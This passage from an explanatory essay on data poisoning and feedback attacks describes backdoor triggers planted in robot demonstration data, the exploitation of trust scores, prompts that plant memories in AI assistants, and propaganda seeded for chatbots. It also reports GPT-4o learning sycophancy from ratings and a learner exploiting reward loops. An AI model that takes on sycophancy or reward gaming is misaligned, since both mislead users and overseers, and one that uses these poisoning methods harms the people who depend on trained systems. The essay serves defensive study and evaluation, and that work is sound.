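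| Assumes they match | Helper | 0.65 | 0.35 | Finds the sticker |
| Assumes they match | Tricker | 0.65 | 0.35 | Looks in the wrong place |

These probabilities are surprisingly cautious for people who had been right, or wrong, six times out of six. A simple count reproduces them. The helper indicated the left three times, and the sticker was there every time. A common precaution with small samples is to add one imaginary trial for each outcome, which turns three out of three into four out of five, or 0.8. The robot has no record of this helper indicating the left when the sticker was on the right, so it uses 0.5 for that case. It doesn't yet know which case applies, so it averages the two and gets 0.65. Even a thousand honest trials couldn't raise this figure above 0.75. The figure ranks the two positions and doesn't estimate how honest the person is.

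The robot's success is also weaker evidence for the value of a theory of mind than it appears. The programmers supplied the rule for recording a misleading trial, so the robot did not discover deception for itself. In this network, the person's belief affects the robot's choice only through what the person indicates, so once the robot has seen the indication, its estimate of the belief makes no difference to where it looks. The robot could also have identified the tricker simply by tallying how often each person's advice led to the sticker.

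Vinanzi and colleagues separate belief from indication partly because this should help the robot tell a liar from someone who is honestly mistaken. However, their robot records every misleading suggestion as a deception. They also told each person to be either always right or always wrong, so nobody in the experiment made an honest mistake.

### How someone could exploit the trust model

A liar could earn the robot's trust by helping it first, then mislead it later. The robot starts to distrust a person only when misleading trials outnumber helpful ones. Someone who has helped six times can therefore mislead it up to six times before its trust falls to zero, and someone who has helped for a year can mislead it for much longer. A liar can also help with low-stakes tasks, such as finding stickers, and lie about dangers such as stairs.

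A robot that stopped trusting people after one mistake would resist this attack but would also reject many honest teachers. Children seem to follow this rule at first and later drop it. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) found that three-year-olds mistrusted informants who made a single error, while four-year-olds compared how often informants were wrong. Those three-year-olds were warier than the ones who trusted trickers in Vanderbilt and colleagues' study, so the way an experiment presents false information evidently affects whether children trust its source.

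Vinanzi and colleagues' robot gives surprising betrayals extra weight only when it meets a stranger. It then draws on its memories of everyone it has met, in which a surprising trial can count two or three times and unimportant ones fade. It samples five of these memories, adds a copy of each with left and right swapped, and builds the stranger's network from these ten trials. One betrayal can therefore make the robot trust strangers less, while counting only once against the person who committed it.

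If everyone the robot has met was honest, it credits a stranger with ten helpful trials, four more than a person has after completing the six familiarisation trials. In simulations with eight earlier acquaintances, the robot tended to trust the next person if it had met mostly helpers and to distrust that person if it had met mostly trickers. A few liars could therefore make the robot distrust an honest babysitter before it met her.

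Distrust is useful in this game because there are only two positions. If a known tricker indicates the left, the sticker must be on the right. With ten positions, ruling one out would leave nine. A tricker who realises that the robot does the opposite of what he indicates can mislead it by telling the truth. The same symmetry prevents the choice formula from distinguishing an honest guest from a consistent liar with the opposite preference.

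The robot's trust also depends on recognising faces. If the robot mistakes the tricker for the mother, it follows his advice, and if it mistakes the mother for the tricker, it looks where she said not to. In both cases, it records the result under the wrong person. Vinanzi and colleagues don't report how often the recogniser failed or how many people took part.

A trust score needs some outcomes that the robot can check. The game's most helpful feature is that it provides them, since the robot soon finds out where the sticker was. When a guest shows the robot where the family keeps its toys, the robot gets no such result to check his claim against.

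Such experiments appear to be rare, and this one tests whom a robot should believe but doesn't measure what happens when false gestures become training data for the model that controls the robot. Nobody can yet give a poisoning rate for gestures that is comparable to the rates for ratings or documents.

### Well-meaning teachers who get it wrong

Honest people can mislead a learner by rewarding it in the way that comes naturally to them. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people online to train virtual dogs with rewards and punishments. Each dog moved along a row of four tiles, with its home just past the right-hand end. Participants had to teach it to go right from every tile.

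The dogs used Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning. A dog stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a on tile s. When it moves to tile s′ and receives a reward r, it updates that value to

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available on the next tile. The learning rate α sets how strongly the new experience counts, and γ sets how much the dog cares about later rewards.

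The dog started on the tile next to its home, so rewarding it for going home taught it nothing about the other three tiles. The best strategy was to punish it for going home, drive it to the far left and then teach it to turn right on each tile. A simulated teacher that knew the update formula and could see the dog's stored values needed 11 steps on average, whatever the values of α and γ.

People did fairly well when α was large and γ was small, but still fell short of the best strategy. Showing them how each possible reward would change the dog's stored values helped only a little. A small γ probably helps because the dog then treats praise as a judgment of its last step, which is how people tend to mean it.

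With a larger γ, the learner also tries to accumulate praise over time. Chuang and colleagues describe earlier work in which learners found loops that kept earning praise without finishing the task. For example, if a robot gets 1 point for putting a toy in the basket and loses only 0.2 for taking it out, it gains 0.8 points each time it repeats the cycle. The mother's ratings therefore teach it to empty and refill the basket forever, even though she rated each action correctly.

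These results make it harder to filter out bad feedback. An attacker with the simulated teacher's knowledge could steer the dog faster than a well-meaning owner could. A filter that threw out punishments for going home, because that is the goal, would remove the first steps of the best lesson.

Robotics researchers have also studied inaccurate feedback. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz published *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* in 2020, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites it in its account of how people can teach an agent.

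### Poisoned demonstrations on a real robot arm

A demonstration needs less interpretation than a pointing gesture because it records the movements themselves. Developers use demonstrations to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Hobbyists and laboratories share many of these recordings online. A developer who downloads them cannot identify the people who made them by their faces and may know nothing about them.

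*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, July 2026) tests how few bad recordings it takes to plant a backdoor. Bühler and Schutera used smolVLA, an open model, to control an inexpensive SO-101 arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They trained the model on 320 clean episodes of 15 seconds each, then made versions with one or three poisoned episodes added. The trigger was a single word in the written instruction, and the poisoned episodes paired it with one fixed arm position.

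| Poisoned episodes | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger | How the arm moved with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | About 50% | 27.8% | Roughly as usual |
| One (0.3%) | About 50% | 6.7% | Roughly as usual, but it rarely finished the task |
| Three (0.9%) | About 50% | 0% | To the fixed position |

In the first row, the strange word alone cut the success rate of a model that had never seen a poisoned episode from about 50% to 27.8%, so poisoning explains only part of the drop to 6.7%. The right comparison is between 27.8% and 6.7%, or 25 successes in 90 attempts and 6 in 90. That is still a large effect for one poisoned episode, but the arm learned the fixed position that the attacker wanted only with three.

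With three poisoned episodes, the attack worked wherever the word appeared in the instruction, although the word had always come first in training. A developer who tested the arm without the word would probably have noticed nothing wrong. But each model made only 30 attempts without it, and at a success rate of 50%, chance could easily hide a drop of ten percentage points.

Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one model, one kind of arm and one trigger word, and they trained the model once for each number of poisoned episodes. They don't know whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned episodes or on their share of the training data. One community collection for LeRobot, the open-source platform they used, had about 22,900 episodes. An attacker would need to poison about 230 of them if the share matters, but perhaps only three if the number does. The attacker wouldn't need a robot,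 because they could edit other people's recordings.

### Other triggers and more elaborate attacks

A backdoor that makes a robot arm do something specific could be more dangerous than one that only freezes it. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on vision-language-action models, includes a backdoor that makes the robot carry out a long sequence of actions the attacker chose in advance. The trigger combines an object in the camera's view with a phrase in the instruction. *AttackVLA* tested this backdoor in simulation and on physical robots. A tester is less likely to find a two-part trigger by accident, but the attacker has to influence both the room and the instruction to use it.

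Visible triggers can fail when the surroundings change, so Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. They report attack success rates above 90% across five models and five real-world tasks, with no loss of ordinary performance. Someone watching the camera feed or reading the instructions would have no reason to suspect anything. An owner might set off the backdoor by accident by leaving the arm in that position.

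In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot follow an attacker's chosen path by poisoning only 1% of the demonstrations. On one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the robot followed that path 86.4% of the time when the trigger was present and completed its normal task 95.2% of the time without it.

This is about the same poisoning rate as Bühler and Schutera's three episodes, but the two attacks require very different access. Huang and colleagues first optimised the appearance, position and size of a trigger object against the model. They then trained the model so that the clean and poisoned lessons didn't interfere. Only someone who controls the training, such as a supplier of ready-made models, could do that, so the 86.4% doesn't measure the danger from strangers who upload a few recordings to a shared dataset.

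Bühler and Schutera's attack needs only the recordings, but a program that looks for motionless episodes should easily find the poisoned ones, because neither the camera picture nor the arm's target changes for their entire 15 seconds. An attacker could use more natural movements to avoid detection, though these might take more episodes to teach. Bühler and Schutera suggest checking recorded movements for anomalies but did not test this. They also cite work in which cleaning up instructions failed to stop backdoors in these models.

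Tracing a suspicious recording to its contributor would also help, but robotics has few tools for it. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) proposes provenance records for robot test data and reports no known earlier study that modelled provenance for robotics data.

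## What has happened to systems in use

In a laboratory, researchers know which inputs are false because they wrote them. When something goes wrong with a system in use, outsiders mostly depend on the company that runs it for information, and companies rarely publish their logs or training data. Some well-known attempts to poison a system are therefore documented without any record of their effect. In other cases the system was clearly affected, but nobody was attacking it.

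### Tay: learning or echoing?

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that it had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then, which is more than one a second and too many for anyone to check as they appeared.

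Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't explain how the attack worked. Some users had reportedly got Tay to post offensive tweets simply by asking it to repeat what they wrote. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) adds that other offensive tweets were Tay's own.

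Tay shows that strangers will try to corrupt a chatbot on its first day, but it is unclear how much Tay learned from them. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay added phrases to its vocabulary when users asked it to repeat them. That would be poisoning through conversation, whereas repeating a sentence on request isn't learning. The tweets that nobody dictated fit this theory, but Tay could have drawn them from text it learned before its release or from earlier lines in the same conversation. Finding out would require comparing its answers to new users before and after the attack.

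Microsoft had prepared for abuse with filters, user studies and stress tests, as Neowin reported. The company had expected Tay to improve as more people talked to it, but later deleted the tweets and suspended the experiment.

### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

The attempts on Gmail are better documented, at least in how they were made and why. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam, and these reports can influence what the filter learns. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning*, a survey based on his anti-abuse work at Google, that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping to change what the filter blocked. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

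Bursztein didn't say whether any of these attacks affected the filter's decisions, how many false reports they involved or what Google changed in response. His general advice was that developers should make sure a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply much of the training data, and should run a new filter alongside the old one to see how far their decisions differ. They should also not release a filter that misclassifies a trusted, curated set of attacks and normal messages.

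Suppose spammers use 1,000 accounts to send a million false reports. If the developer accepts only 20 reports from each account, 20,000 get through. The spammers would need 50,000 accounts to get all million accepted, and they might be able to buy them. According to Bursztein, limits on how much each account can do have helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. A cap therefore makes a Sybil attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

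False feedback can also make good content look bad. Bursztein reports that users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in 2017. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake votes, because attackers have boosted innocent people's content in the hope that Google would penalise those people. If a service automatically lowered its trust in every source with suspicious support, attackers could discredit honest sources by faking support for them.

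### Sincere ratings that did harm

The clearest case of a deployed system learning bad behaviour from ratings involved no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

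Some invented numbers show how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 70% of the weight on the main signal and 30% on the ratings, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.69. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer comes out ahead by 0.75 to 0.70, and training now pushes the model toward flattery.

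The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it. No test in the release process measured flattery, and the trial was poorly suited to revealing it because such trials are judged partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

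OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the model's previous version the next day. It then added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The new version plainly learned its behaviour, since the earlier one showed less of it. It is less certain how much came from the votes, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time.

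Paid workers can also mislead a developer without meaning harm. Developers who hire people to write examples want human writing, but a worker may hand in a language model's writing instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. The team estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that detects synthetic text.

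The sample was small and language models are especially good at the task, so the figure may not hold for other work. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated language model use at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use roughly in half.

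Both studies concern writers. Raters who ask a chatbot which of two answers is better would be harder to catch, because a click leaves much less evidence than a paragraph. A reward model trained on their choices would learn the chatbot's preferences, while its developer believed they were human. The payment records would correctly show which account submitted the work, but not who or what produced it.

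### Companies that plant notes in an assistant's memory

Many websites have a button for summarising the page with an AI assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies had hidden instructions in these buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both the request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

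Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in 60 days of links from email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. All were real businesses, not criminal groups. Many had probably never written an attack themselves, because free tools and website plugins supplied the code.

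These prompts have a lasting effect only if the assistant saves the note. Microsoft showed that this can happen by using a fictional website, which an assistant then stored in its memories as a trusted source. But Microsoft didn't count how many real notes the 50 prompts had produced or how many recommendations they had changed, and said only that results varied between assistants and over time. The sample also leaves out buttons whose links were never emailed, so 50 is the minimum number of prompts and is little guide to how many people were affected.

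The notes could have effects beyond advertising. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too. One prompt also promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known one.

Microsoft said it had added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours. One protection separates the user's instructions from outside content. That should help against instructions inside a web page, but a prefilled prompt appears in the box where the user types, so the assistant may treat it as the user's own request. Users who think to check can also inspect their stored memories and delete any they don't recognise.

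### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The project concluded that the network was probably publishing for machines to read, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

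NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether chatbots repeated claims from a Moscow-based "news" network. It reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that they did so in a third of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure and offered a different explanation.

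| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three phrasings | 13 prompts, each entered eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two teams found links to the network at fairly similar rates. Their results differ mainly in how often chatbots accepted the claims, and much of that gap could come from their methods. NewsGuard used three phrasings: one that was neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim.

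Critics fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and without results for each phrasing, it is hard to say what an ordinary user would see. But trick questions can't fully explain the chatbots' false answers. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact and cited the Pravda network.

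The Harvard study has weaknesses too. Three of its four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so repeating 13 prompts gave much less information than 416 separate questions would have. Only three prompts concerned widely debunked claims.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic uses whatever it finds. Of the 34 answers with links, 14 were responses to prompts from NewsGuard and 20 to the team's own narrow questions, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The team argues that if the network had successfully groomed the models, links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

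That argument is weaker than it looks, because both theories predict trouble on obscure topics. Poisoned text should have the most effect where little honest text contradicts it, as in a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research group ISD, even describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network doesn't seem to aim at obscure subjects, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered it. But republishing in bulk will still fill some voids by accident.

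The evidence of intent is also indirect. According to NewsGuard, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Dougan's remark doesn't establish TigerWeb's intent. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Sunlight Project's researchers refer to a "potential intent".

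A chatbot can also link to a site without endorsing its claims. In the Harvard study, nearly all the links came from Copilot, while Gemini supported false claims most often. Only four of the 34 answers that linked to the network used it to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the network as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which could still make a propaganda site look respectable.

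### Telling training from live search

A link shows that a chatbot's search found a page, but not that the model learned anything from it. The most direct check is to ask the same question with search switched off. If the false claim disappears, search supplied it; if it remains, the model may have learned it in training, or a leading question may have prompted it. Dates also help, because a model can't have learned a story invented after its training data ended. Neither audit reported these comparisons.

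The distinction affects the remedy. A search provider can remove a site from its results in a day, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

Researchers can also search the training text where developers have published it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for finding harmful material in FineWeb, a large open collection of web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted state-media articles from the same family of collections by matching their web addresses. Finding an article in such a collection proves that a model could have learned from it, but not that it changed the model's answers.

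Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, first searched CulturaX, another open training collection, for documents that shared long passages with state-coordinated articles in Chinese media. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

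Commercial training sets are secret, so the team tested whether commercial models had memorised the material. They picked 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed the phrases 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web. Messing, one of the team, later reported substantially higher rates for newer models.

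To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect in the same direction, so training on Chinese text alone does not explain the whole effect. But Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese before, and the articles came at the end of its training, so 6,400 would probably have much less effect if mixed into the pretraining of a large commercial model.

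Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. In a blind test, annotators judged the Chinese answer to a political question more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of pairs, according to the project's website. Other differences between Chinese and English writing could contribute to that gap. The researchers acknowledge that no single piece of their evidence is decisive, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains the whole pattern.

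This is good evidence that propaganda on the web can affect a model through training, as the Sunlight Project feared. But it isn't poisoning as defined here, because they believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Applying the same tests to the Pravda network's articles would do much more to settle the dispute than counting links again.

It also suggests that blocking known sources may not keep most propaganda out of training data. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites; the rest were on other people's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network's domains from its training data. If the network's claims spread as widely as China's did, excluding those domains would miss most of the copies. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, which could catch some of those copies but may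 discard honest Russian writing on the same subjects.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Tay failed in public, so the failure could not be hidden. The attempts on Gmail and the planted memories are known only because Google and Microsoft searched their own data and chose to publish what they found. Another company could have kept the same findings private, or never looked.

These cases show that people, and some ordinary businesses, try to mislead learning systems through conversation, ratings and memory. Their success rate can't be compared with the laboratory figures, because neither Google nor Microsoft said how many attempts had worked.

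These cases are also biased towards attacks that people can notice. None involved a backdoor, but that is weak evidence that nobody has planted one, because users who never encounter the trigger would have nothing to report.

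## Tests of source trust: weighting people by their record and motives

Vinanzi and colleagues' robot could keep a record of each person's honesty because it soon found out where the sticker was. A developer who pays for ratings usually can't check them this way, because the ratings are supposed to supply the answer. But when several people rate the same items, the pattern of their agreement gives some indication of who is reliable.

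### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had judged the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic and sometimes disagreed. Nobody knew the right answers, so Dawid and Skene estimated the answers and the doctors' error rates together:

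1. Guess the answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against those guesses.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to raters who scored well.
4. Score the raters again using these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each mark the same 20 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They all agree on 12. Of the other eight, Cal is the only one to disagree on five, Ben on two and Ann on one. In the simplest version of the method, we assume that each rater has a single accuracy and that the two labels are equally common.

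| Estimated accuracy | Ann | Ben | Cal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with the majority vote | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| After one recalculation | 95% | 89% | 72% |
| When the figures settle | 98% | 86% | 71% |

Repeating the calculation changes the verdict on one answer, where Ben and Cal outvoted Ann. The first recalculation gives Ben and Cal a 59% chance of being right, but the last gives Ann a 79% chance because she has proved much more reliable on other answers.

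Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true answer. That exposes a rater who marks everything safe. If 90% of the answers are safe, this rater is right 90% of the time, but the labels carry no information.

Agreement is enough because it depends on accuracy in a known way. If two raters have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, then

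2 × (share of answers on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. But the equations have a second solution, the liar's mirror world again, in which Ann is right 2% of the time, Ben 14% and Cal 29%. Starting from the majority vote excludes this solution, but only by assuming that most people are usually right.

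Independence is the less reliable assumption. Suppose Ben and Cal are two accounts belonging to one attacker and always agree. Under the equation, both then have a perfect estimated accuracy, and Ann's estimated accuracy is how often she agrees with them. Adding honest raters helps, because they also tend to agree with one another, but the attacker can respond by opening more accounts.

### Weighting the votes

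Once a developer has an accuracy p for each rater, and if the raters make their mistakes independently, the best way to combine yes-or-no votes is to give each one the weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

and add up the weights on each side. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. A coin-flipper has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

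Five of the 60% raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% rater narrowly outvotes them. The 90% rater has a 54% chance of being right in this case, and a sixth opponent would reverse the result.

An attacker who takes over the trusted account also gains its weight, and can now outvote five honest people. Suppose the account had been right 90 times out of 100 and the attacker always lies. After two lies, the five can outvote it, but its weight doesn't fall to zero until it has told 80. Both figures assume that somebody discovers the lies.

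Weighting people by their record would not catch a patient attacker. Someone who lies once in every ten votes has the same record as an honest person who makes a mistake once in every ten, but the liar can choose which vote to falsify. Keeping a separate record for each topic makes it harder to build trust on easy questions and exploit it on important ones, though each record is then based on fewer answers.

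Another remedy is to cap the weight of any single account. With a cap of 1, three 60% raters can overrule the 90% rater. When all three disagree with the 90% rater, the 90% rater is right 73% of the time, so the cap makes the system less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

### Separating helpful users from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) at Meta AI tested whether it is better to judge each message separately or to consider its author's other messages too. They trained a classifier on 200 labelled examples to recognise unsafe messages. They assigned about ten examples to each simulated user and made half the users trolls.

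To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the labels in the rest. One filter removed every message whose label disagreed with the prediction, and another removed every user who had too many disagreements. A third removed the worst users and then the suspicious messages from everyone else. The fourth combined each message's score with the average score of its author's other messages, and removed the message if the combined score fell below a threshold.

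The table gives the finished classifier's error rate, counting safe and unsafe messages equally.

| What the filter removed | No trolls | Trolls who reversed 80% of labels | Trolls who marked everything safe | Trolls who wrote subtle abuse and marked it safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
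| The worst users, then suspicious messages | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Messages with a low combined score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Exactly the bad data (an ideal filter) | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

An author's history helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a filter's labels differ from 30% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's. One mismatch multiplies the odds that the user is a troll by only 2.3, but eight mismatches in ten messages multiply them by about 160. In the second column, removing whole users still did worse than removing individual messages, because these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly and the filter removed those too.

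The best method in that column also discarded many honest labels. Only 54% of the messages it removed had false labels, and losing even one honest label is noticeable in a set of 200 examples.

No filter helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls (last column). Removing suspicious users caught 63% of the trolls' messages with no false alarms, yet the classifier ended up worse than with no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was the lack of any correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. Removing false labels doesn't supply the missing correct ones, which is why an attacker who picks a neglected subject is so hard to stop.

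The team also looked at real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. Paid workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality. The researchers then compared filters on 527 messages from 81 conversations, and filters that also used each user's other messages again did better. But this test measured only how well the filters spotted bad messages, and the team didn't train a chatbot on the messages that remained.

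All these gains depend on trolls keeping the same account, because an attacker who opens a new one for every message leaves no history to examine.

### Limiting what one person can change

A developer can also limit everyone's influence without deciding who is honest. Suppose robots in five homes share one setting for how much detergent to use. Four owners want 40, 45, 50 and 55 millilitres. The fifth wants everyone to use 100. If the robots average the five requests, the fifth owner gets 58 by answering honestly, but 100 by asking for 310. If they use the median, the result is 50 either way.

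The median works as long as most of the requests are genuine. If the fifth owner has five accounts and the other four homes have one each, the fifth owner sets the median. Similarly, a majority vote needs more than 2q sources if q of them are false. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

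Their paper concerns federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. Each device calculates a gradient, the direction and size of the change that would make the model fit its data better, and sends it to a central server. A "Byzantine" device can send any gradient at all. Some researchers had dismissed this threat as unrealistic when the devices themselves can be trusted. A data poisoner seems much weaker, because the poisoner's device calculates its gradient correctly, but from false data.

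Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the two attackers can do equal harm. In their setting, each user n has a personal model θₙ that fits their own data Dₙ, and a penalty R keeps it close to the shared model ρ. Training minimises

Σ lossₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ).

If a gradient attack that converges can steer ρ to some target, then a false dataset can steer it as close to that target as the attacker wants. The attacker picks a personal model that would pull ρ toward the target, then invents a large dataset that this model fits. The system is designed to learn whatever a user's data supports, so it learns the attacker's model too. Checking that every device computed correctly therefore doesn't protect against this attack.

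The theorem assumes a constant learning rate and convex losses, which means that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It also assumes that anyone who supplies enough honest data gets the personal model they want. Large neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover chatbots.

The choice of penalty R affects how strongly one user can pull the shared model. If R is the squared distance between the user's model and the shared one, the pull grows without limit as the two move apart, as in an average, whereas if R is the plain distance, every user's pull has the same maximum, as in a median. Farhadkhani and colleagues report that switching from squared to plain distance stopped attackers from manipulating the model at will in their experiments.

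However, the equivalence also carries over an older impossibility result, that any robust method becomes more vulnerable as honest users differ more. In the detergent example, the fifth owner can move the median only between 45 and 50. If the other four had wanted 10, 40, 60 and 90, the fifth could have moved it anywhere between 40 and 60.

Variety also makes it unfair to treat unusual answers as errors. Suppose one rater in ten speaks a dialect in which a certain word is a slur. That rater marks the word as abusive, the other nine mark it as harmless, and a method that assumes a single right answer rates the dialect speaker as less reliable. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that discarding outliers in content moderation can amount to ignoring minorities' views. An attacker can exploit this concern by claiming that a false dataset is a sincere minority opinion.

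A developer might be able to tell dissenters who share knowledge from those making unrelated mistakes by collecting raters' reasons or checking whether the dissenters agree with each other. But a group of fake accounts also agrees, so the developer would still need other evidence that the dissenters are different people.

### Bounds on an attacker who adapts

Most proofs about defences assume that the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training starts. A chatbot that keeps learning from feedback lets an attacker see how the last lie worked and adjust the next one. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed what they describe as the first general framework for limiting the damage from such an attacker. The limit, called a certificate, holds for every strategy the attacker could use.

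In their model, the learner has parameters θ and updates them after each data point. With a fixed probability ε, the data point comes from the attacker, who has seen everything so far and picks any value z from an allowed set. Otherwise it comes from honest users. If θ′ stands for the parameters after the update, then for any function V,

long-run average harm ≤ the maximum over θ and z of [expected V(θ′) + harm(θ) − V(θ)].

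The inequality holds because each step's V(θ′) becomes the next step's V(θ), so over a long run these terms cancel and only the harm is left. It takes skill to find a V that makes the limit tight.

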